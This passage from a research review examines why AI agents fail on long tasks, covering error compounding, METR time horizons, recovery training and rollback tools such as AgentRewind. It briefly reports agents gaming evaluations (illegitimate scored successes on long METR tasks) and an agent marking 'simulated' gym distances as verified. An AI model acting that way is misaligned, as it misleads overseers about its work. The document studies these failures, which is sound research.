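The remaining runs have failed for good. After 100 steps, 88% of runs are on track, and after 1,000 steps only 37% are. The last two rows of the table change one number each:

| Version | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 37% | 0.004% |
| 30% recovery per step | 97% | 97% |
| 30% recovery, one error in ten irreversible | 88% | 37% |
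| 60% recovery, one error in ten irreversible | 89% | 37% |
| 30% recovery, one error in twenty irreversible | 92% | 60% |

If an agent already recovers from mistakes reasonably quickly, its success over a long run depends almost entirely on the errors it can't undo. Over 1,000 steps, doubling the recovery rate has no effect, but halving the share of irreversible errors raises the success rate from 37% to 60%.

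These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any agent. In the model, the error and recovery rates never change, an agent makes no further errors while off track, and it has as many steps as it needs. Constant rates are the most doubtful assumption, because one mistake may make the next more likely.

### Learners that never see their own mistakes

Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language model agents existed. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's choices from records of the expert at work. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the records contain few examples of how to recover from one. An agent that makes a mistake can end up in a situation unlike any in its training, where it is likely to make another.

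*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates, and shows that this bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice at an average rate ε in the situations the expert visits. Over *T* steps, the learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. For *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10.

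Such a low error rate can do so much harm when the errors come early. An average error rate of 0.001 per step adds up to a total error probability of 0.1 over 100 steps. If all of that probability falls on the first step, one run in ten goes wrong immediately and may incur the maximum loss of 1 on each of the 100 steps, which gives an average loss of 10 per run. If the errors are spread evenly, the average loss is at most about 5.

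*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method in which the learner acts during training and the expert labels the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. The learner also trains on these labels. The bound on the extra cost becomes *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one deviation can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the extra cost is at most 0.2 instead of 10.

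This improvement depends on *u* being small. If a wrong first step makes the task impossible, even an expert who takes over at once may incur the full cost of 100. Then *u* = 100 and the bound is 10 again, so practice at recovering helps only with errors that can still be corrected.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation does better than the quadratic bound suggests. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy and trains with logarithmic loss, as in ordinary next-token training. If the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner uses the same policy at every step, the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the horizon. If reward can build up at every step, the number grows only in proportion to the horizon.

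One reason is that longer demonstrations contain more examples, so ε can fall as tasks get longer. If doubling *T* to 200 also halves ε to 0.0005, *T*²ε rises from 10 to 20, rather than to the 40 it would reach with ε fixed. The quadratic bound is still correct for a fixed ε. Foster, Block and Misra also show that, without further assumptions, letting the learner consult the expert as it acts can't improve on this guarantee.

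Training a language model agent on transcripts of successful runs is a form of imitation learning. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in the situations its own mistakes create, which may partly explain the high scores of the trained ALFWorld agents.

### Errors in the context

A language model agent's mistakes also stay in its context. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this causes further mistakes, using an addition task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more words and must add their numbers to a running total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies all the necessary knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out the plan.

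The first models tested were Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. With one word per turn, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

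Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Either the growing context or the errors in it could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones with a chosen error rate. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. In these larger models, a long context alone hardly lowered accuracy, at least up to 100 turns, but past errors still did, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues an error-filled record with more errors.

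The scoring could exaggerate this effect, but it can't explain much of it. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model that corrected an old mistake would be marked wrong on that turn. But none of these models could reliably add more than six numbers at once without written reasoning, so they could hardly have recalculated 100 turns.

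Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. It probably also helped that they worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models that did not reason, but this method suits a running total, where the model needs only the last value. Telling models to check their previous totals helped some at first, but it filled up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

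Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers newer models could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. The counts were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's count would mean about one error per 10,000 additions. These models are all from 2025, and unlike agents, they received no new information partway through.

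Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, looked like self-conditioning. The usual sign was an agent repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent that misunderstood the task at the start would also repeat mistakes, even if its past errors didn't influence it.

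### Harder steps in longer tasks

Adding text to a model's context can cause errors over a long run, even when the text contains no errors and is meant to help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates three things a model must do over hundreds of steps: recognise records it has seen before, process the current record and keep a count. The model made more recognition errors as the run grew longer. It made no counting errors, but when irrelevant text preceded each step, the count failed in every run. When the rules were repeated before each step, recognition errors appeared in every run within 25 steps.

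*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests whether a step has the same error rate in a short task as in a long one. The task is a chain of small calculations, *x*ₖ = *a*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ, with the values of *a* and *b* given in two lists. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B with reasoning got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

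In a second experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. These rates count only runs in which every earlier step was correct, so earlier mistakes can't be the cause. With Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The effect was even larger with gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the steps common to both was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

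Error rates on short tasks are therefore a poor basis for predicting error rates on long ones. When Zhao split the task and gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to the short-task level. In practice, someone would have to verify that starting value.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Measurements on more realistic tasks come mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it, not how long the agent works, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

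*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that these results fit a constant hazard, meaning a fixed risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This is the no-recovery model with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Under a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15, and its 99% horizon would be 51 seconds.

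Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better, with a success rate of about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord puts it at 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than Ord thought.

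In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ).

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. In February, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

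The three shapes below have the same 50% horizon but give very different success rates on other lengths:

| Task length | Constant hazard | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling hazard is better for very long tasks and worse for short ones. The last column also matches the human success rate at 12 hours.

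### Objections to the falling hazard

A hazard that seems to fall across many tasks may not fall within any of them. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard within each task is constant, but the averages look different:

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
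| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% |

A constant hazard that gave a 45% success rate at one hour would give 20% at two hours and 4% at four. The average success rate falls more slowly because agents fail nearly all the long hard tasks, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type with a gentle enough slope could come from tasks with constant hazards, or even rising ones.

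METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks.

Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If they both succeed more often than that, the hazard rises within the task. None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found a falling hazard. In the older version of the data, all five estimates for the strongest models pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data gave less consistent results, and the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared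 when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

Even this method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the arithmetic experiments show that an assumption like this can be wrong. If long tasks are harder from the start, the method makes the hazard seem to rise more steeply than it does. Data on success at the end of a task can't show whether the hazard rises or falls during the task.

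How long a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

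### The latest time horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test has few long tasks. The version METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR currently estimates a doubling time of 129 days, and that reviewers judged at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

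The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For recent models, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

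METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

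### Hazard and recovery

In the recovery model from the start of this section, recovery lowers the hazard but hardly affects how it changes over a run. With 30% recovery and one error in ten irreversible, the risk of an irreversible error settles at about 0.097% per step. Recovery extends the half-life from 69 steps to about 714, yet the hazard is constant even though the agent recovers from nearly all its other errors. The model therefore doesn't support Hamilton's reading of a falling hazard as a sign that agents correct their errors, or Ord's earlier reading of a constant hazard as a sign that they don't.

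The hazard can fall within a task only if the agent or its situation changes along the way. An agent might recover faster as it learns how a program works, or write tests early that catch later mistakes. But the hazard would also fall if an agent misread 30% of its tasks at the start and never made another error. That agent would succeed on 70% of tasks of any length without correcting anything.

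To measure recovery, researchers have to follow a run after its first error. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, which shows when runs first go wrong but not whether they recover. In ALFWorld, researchers could measure both by tracking the remaining distance *L* and counting how often it rises and how often the agent then brings it back to its earlier value.

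## Early mistakes that could be repaired but are not

He and colleagues tracked the remaining distance *L* in this way through 420 ALFWorld runs by three Qwen3 models from 2025. They then tested failed runs by one of the models and found that it could usually still have completed the task after its first mistake.

### Pivotal mistakes in ALFWorld

Each model attempted 140 tasks, with at most 30 turns per task. He and colleagues replayed every run alongside a planning program called the oracle, which can read the facts that ALFWorld hides from the agent. At every turn, the oracle recalculates *L* and gives the oracle action, which is the first action of a shortest route to the goal. Any action that raises *L* counts as a pivotal mistake.

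| Model | Failed runs, out of 140 | Failed runs with a pivotal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 111 | 72 (65%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81 | 48 (59%) |

Of the 262 failed runs, 155 (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. The first one came at a median of turn 8 to 12, depending on the model, and the agents then continued for an average of 18 to 21 more turns without completing the task. Some of their failure to recover may be due to the set-up, which let them see only the last five turns of their history. In the other 107 failed runs, the agents never moved away from the goal but ran out of turns.

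He and colleagues don't report how many successful runs contain a pivotal mistake, so the 59% alone does not show that these mistakes cause failure, and their replays are better evidence.

### Replaying the failed runs

The replays covered the 72 failed runs of Qwen3-8B that contained a pivotal mistake. Each replay went back to the first such mistake in a run, changed one thing and let the same model finish the task. Each test was repeated four to eight times.

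| Change | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4–13% |
| The model chooses again at the same turn | 7% | 2–12% |
| Oracle action at one later turn | 17% | 8–28% |
| Oracle action instead of the mistake | 59% | 48–70% |
| Mistake stands, oracle actions on the next two turns | 58% | 48–69% |
| Mistake stands, oracle actions on the next three turns | 62% | 51–73% |

The model did no better when it chose again (second row), so the mistakes were not random slips. Correcting the mistake raised success from 8% to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and guiding the model for the next two turns worked about as well.

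However, two guided turns are a lot of help, because the shortest route from these mistakes to the goal averaged roughly five or six turns, and the guidance covered about a third of it. The oracle also has every object's location and could lead the agent straight to an egg it had not found. The result shows that the agent could still complete the task, but not that it needed only a little help.

This counts against calling such errors irreversible, because no amount of help could lead to success after an irreversible error. He and colleagues later trained an agent that completed the task from at least 60 of these 72 mistakes, within the remaining turns and without the oracle, so at least 83% of the mistakes were recoverable in the strict sense. Low recovery rates, like those behind the phrase "effectively irreversible" in the FLARE study, can therefore reflect what an agent has learned rather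 than what the task allows. But few actions in ALFWorld are irreversible, so the 83% is weak evidence about environments where actions do lasting damage.

### Why ordinary training may not teach recovery

He and colleagues first tried a standard method called on-policy distillation, in which a student model attempts the task and a teacher model scores every token of the student's responses. Here the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. After 120 training steps, Qwen3-8B failed 56% of the tasks, down from 79%. But the share of tasks that it failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

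The training suppressed the original mistakes. At the pivotal turns, the median probability of the wrong action fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. The probability of the oracle action rose by a large factor but was still below 0.01 at every one of these turns. Most of the probability must have gone to other actions. Some of those may also have been acceptable, but the model again failed about seven in ten of the 72 tasks.

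Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, because it can reward only the actions that a model tries. GRPO, a common method, runs each task several times and favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If an action has a probability of 0.01, eight attempts from the same state will include it only 7.7% of the time. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from them.

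### How PivotOPD trains recovery

PivotOPD, the method that He and colleagues propose, combines this kind of reinforcement learning with examples of what to do at and after a pivotal mistake. It does not use the oracle. A round of training on ALFWorld goes like this:

1. The student attempts each task eight times.
2. A teacher, normally a larger model, reads each run and its outcome. It picks up to five turns where the student may have gone wrong and names a better action for each. If the student did something else, PivotOPD treats the turn as pivotal.
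3. For prevention, a frozen copy of the student receives a hint that names the better action, then rescores the student's original response. The student learns to avoid the tokens that the hinted copy finds less likely.
4. For recovery, the mistake stands. The teacher names a good next action from the resulting state, and the hinted copy writes a response that reasons its way to an action. The student trains on this response without seeing the hint.
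5. The training program carries out the action in a copy of the household and repeats step 4 from there.

In failed runs with a pivotal mistake, one teacher's picks included the oracle's first pivotal turn or one next to it 71% of the time, and another teacher's did so 84% of the time. The same number of random picks would have done so 34% and 28% of the time, respectively.

Prevention and recovery use opposite directions of the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

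*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)), summed over all actions *a*.

KL divergence weights each action by its probability under the distribution written first. Prevention uses reverse KL, *D*(student ‖ hinted copy), so actions the student almost never takes hardly count. Recovery uses forward KL, *D*(hinted copy ‖ student), so actions the hinted copy favours count heavily.

In an invented example, the student has picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training would push the raw score behind each action's probability up or down:

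| Next action | Student | Hinted copy | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the tomato | 0.990 | 0.10 | −0.051 | −0.890 |
| Go to the fridge | 0.009 | 0.10 | +0.042 | +0.091 |
| Put the tomato back | 0.001 | 0.80 | +0.009 | +0.799 |

Reverse KL lowers the score for heating the tomato, but it raises the score for going to the fridge more than the score for the right action, because the student was already more likely to go to the fridge. Forward KL raises the score for the right action about 90 times as strongly as reverse KL does. The update in PivotOPD differs slightly from exact forward KL, but the strength of both depends on the hinted copy's probability instead of the student's.

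### Results of PivotOPD

He and colleagues compared PivotOPD with 13 other training methods on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of questions that the agent answers with a search engine. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Student and task | Untrained | GRPO | Best other method | PivotOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 12.4% | 42.7% | 68.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 4.6% | 57.0% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
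| Qwen3-1.7B, search | 25.6% | 37.7% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 21.3% | 35.3% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 7.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, search | 18.4% | 37.5% | 45.6% | 47.4% |

PivotOPD scored highest in every comparison. It led the next-best method by 5.5 to 8.6 points with the smaller student, but by only about 2 points with the larger one, a lead that could be due to chance. The ALFWorld scores may understate how well GRPO works, since the larger student did worse with it than the smaller one.

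To measure recovery directly, the researchers returned to the 72 mistakes and had each version of Qwen3-8B continue eight times from just after each one:

| Version | Completed the task |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 20.3% |
| PivotOPD with prevention only | 45.8% |
| Full PivotOPD | 72.7% |

Recovery training clearly helps the model recover from mistakes, as intended. But the version trained without it also recovered far more often than the untrained model, so much of the improvement probably comes from the model getting better at household tasks in general.

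The effect of recovery training on overall success is less clear. With the 1.7B student on ALFWorld, full PivotOPD scored 73.7% and prevention alone scored 72.5%, although prevention was weighted much more heavily in training when used alone. Prevention also leaves the agent fewer mistakes to recover from. Recovery training mattered more on WebShop, where it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

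Other variants did worse on ALFWorld. Recovery training alone scored 64.7%, and using reverse KL for the recovery step scored 64.5%. Placing the hints at random turns scored 62.6%, which suggests that it matters which turns the training focuses on.

He and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, with a student model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. It raised the share of bugs fixed by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation. The experiment did not test recovery or early mistakes, because the teacher examined only the last action of one failed run per group, after which no turns remained to practise recovering.

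Practising more than one recovery turn also requires an exact copy of the environment at the moment of the mistake. Such a copy is easy to make in ALFWorld but not on a live website. Even in ALFWorld, practising two recovery turns nearly doubled the time per training step.

### Recovery through reinforcement learning

There is some evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach agents to recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training. They gave both versions the same situations in FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid with holes, and in a programming task where the agent can revise its code over several turns.

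In situations drawn from normal runs, the trained model chose better than the untrained one only 43% of the time in FrozenLake and 47% in programming. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these figures rose to 66% and 67%. After the inserted mistake, the trained model also completed the task more often: 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and 38.5% in programming, compared with 22.9%.

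These results are compatible with those from ALFWorld. Zhu and colleagues' model recovered in at least a fifth of cases before training, so training could reward those recoveries. Qwen3-8B recovered from only 8% of its ALFWorld mistakes. Reinforcement learning can probably strengthen a recovery that a model sometimes manages, but it is slow to produce one that the model almost never tries.

Zhu and colleagues found that the trained models' advantage shrank when they had fewer turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. In programming, the reward for whole runs rose during training while the average quality of single steps fell. An agent that relies on recovery does well if it has time to correct itself, but it may be a poor choice where a single wrong action does permanent harm.

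Another approach is to start training from the agent's own failures. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, saved the state of the computer after Qwen3.5-9B failed a command-line task. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then tried to finish the task from there. It was told that the attempt had failed but not why. The researchers trained Qwen on the successful repairs and then used reinforcement learning, with 16 new attempts from each failed state they sampled.

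Qwen's success rate rose from 20.2% to 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of these gains must come from imitating a stronger model and from extra practice on ordinary tasks. But Xie and colleagues report that their agent recovered from all five kinds of error they examined more often than one trained with standard GRPO.

During this training, a prompt asks the agent to recover. In an ordinary run, the agent first has to notice that something is wrong.

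### Whether agents notice their mistakes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators, working from a language model's draft annotations, marked the error that decided each failure. The median run lasted 27 steps, and the median position of this error was step 7. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

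In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a folder containing a software repository. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent spent the next 20 steps building a website in the wrong folder. At step 23, another command reported that that folder was not a repository.

The annotators marked this run as unrecoverable from step 6, but Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" only to mean that they saw no recovery afterwards. The error looks easy to reverse, since the agent could presumably have moved its files into the repository. Replays like those in ALFWorld would show how many of the other "unrecoverable" errors were also repairable.

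Agents made mistakes in successful runs too, and recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because responses counted only if they came before the point where the annotators judged a run unrecoverable, which was often within a step or two of the decisive error.

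*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, by Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, which means that many noticed a mistake and still failed. When there was no error message, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so correcting the first error will not rescue every run.

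The share of mistakes that were new, meaning that they did not follow from an earlier one, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. We would expect this if mistakes cause more mistakes, but hard tasks would produce a similar pattern, because their wrong steps tend to come close together.

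Rahman and colleagues describe the difficulty of long tasks as "one of irreversibility and self-blindness". They also hope that an outside checker could help agents recover from their errors, so they seem to use "irreversibility" to mean that agents don't go back and correct errors, although they could.

An agent can also notice a problem and respond without correcting its cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors occurred a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported those gyms as verified.

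In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, and in 34, agents retried, replanned or responded in some other way. None of these responses fully removed the faulty information. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form.

The sample contains only failed runs, which partly explains why it has no full repairs. A run in which an agent removed the faulty information would have been more likely to succeed, and so to be left out. No human checked Claude's annotations as a whole, though in the runs that had earlier human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the label 59% of the time. In about half of one system's runs, a content filter stopped the main agent and the surrounding program supplied the final answer, so the agent could not correct it.

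### Errors with and without a message

Feedback from the environment seems to make recovery much easier. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of their tasks. Tests often exposed the error and later confirmed the repair. In command-line work, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. The command-line tasks may also have been harder, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

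*ASIWORLD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for 14 much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model played one character in a shared survival game for seven hours, gathering food, making tools, building a house and exploring dungeons.

When the game rejected an action or a character's condition became critical, the agents nearly always recovered eventually. Every agent that began to starve found food, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground later found a valid site. But recovery could be very inefficient. MiMo-v2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid sites and had only seven placement commands accepted.

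Agents were less reliable when they had no signal that a step was missing. Once all 37 parts of a house are finished, adding a lock to its door takes only two pieces of wood and one stone. The game's guide describes the house and the lock on the same page, but the game displayed a counter only for the parts. Of the five agents that completed all 37 parts, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder added the lock, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities.

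The agents chose their own goals, so the last two may not have included a lock in theirs. If they left it out by mistake, they had no wrong action to correct. They could still have added the lock easily, but a check for wrong actions alone would have missed the omission.

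## Returning an agent to an earlier state

An agent that notices a mistake still has to act in the situation the mistake created. Its context contains the wrong assumption and the reasoning built on it, and Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a context can lead to more errors. The mistake may also have changed the environment. If the agent has overwritten a file, telling it to reconsider may change its next decision but won't restore the file.

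He and colleagues trained a model to repair its mistakes from where it stood. Rollback instead returns the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its situation at an earlier step. What happens next depends on what the checkpoint restores:

- If it restores only the context, the faulty reasoning disappears but the file stays overwritten, and the agent has no record of having overwritten it.
- If it restores only the environment, the file comes back, but the context still contains the faulty reasoning and describes a file that no longer exists in that form.
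- If it restores both, they match again, but the agent faces the same choice with the same information and may repeat its mistake.

### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) restores both the agent's context and the contents of its working folder, and adds a note about the failed attempt. Before each model call, it saves the context *c*ₜ and the folder contents *s*ₜ together as a checkpoint *d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ), so the two always come from the same moment.

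AgentRewind gives the agent two extra tools and lets it decide whether to go back. The first tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. The second takes the checkpoint the agent has chosen and a note from the agent, which might record a wrong assumption or an alternative to try. AgentRewind then restores the folder to that checkpoint, cuts the context back to the same point and inserts the notes from all the rewinds so far. It reads the earlier steps from a log without running them again, so commands from before the checkpoint don't take effect twice.

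Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements, with 640 requirements across all tasks. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first unmet requirement, and the agent can try again. A run fails if the agent misses the same requirement in five submissions in a row.

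The order of the steps often matters. In one task, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a software repository's history and also recover colleagues' lost work, which survives only as fragments that no branch points to. Removing the passwords involves deleting such fragments, so an agent that does this first can no longer recover the work. Every task can be solved without rollback if the agent does the steps in the right order.

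### One rewind, step by step

Another task concerns a software library for FITS, a file format for astronomical images. The agent must repair the library and build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files are deliberately broken and must stay exactly as they are. A run with GPT-5.4 mini went like this:

1. The agent repaired the library.
2. It ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode, and the generator overwrote the six broken files with valid images. The submission met the first eight of ten requirements.
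3. The agent chose the checkpoint just before it had run the generator, and wrote a note about the damage this mode causes.
4. AgentRewind restored the six original files and removed the abandoned work from the context. The library repairs remained, because the agent had made them before the checkpoint.
5. With the note in its context, the agent ran the generator in the correct mode, which copies unreadable files and leaves the originals alone. It then met all ten requirements.

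An agent without rollback made the same mistake and tried to recreate the broken files. The library correctly rejected the new files, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run ended at nine out of ten. A third agent restarted the whole task after each failure. Each restart restored the original files but discarded the library repairs, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement.

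Without rollback, overwriting the files probably made the remaining distance *L* infinite, since the agent had no copy of the originals. The rewind tool adds an action that makes *L* finite again. This could matter a lot in long runs, because an agent that recovers well from other mistakes fails mainly through errors it can't undo.

### Results on MettleBench

Without rollback, seven models completed between 28.0% of the tasks (Kimi K2.5) and 73.2% (Qwen3.7-Max). Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies on two of the seven, with three runs of each:

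| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a safety model checking each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart the task with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind scored 25.6 points higher than continuing, and restarting with notes scored 15.8 points higher. The 9.8-point difference between them is a better measure of what an agent gains by choosing where to return. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting was 8.1 points and not statistically significant. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the final scores don't compare the strategies at equal numbers of steps or tokens. But agents that continued stopped improving earliest, so longer runs alone can't explain the difference.

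Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Environment not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note | 51.2% |

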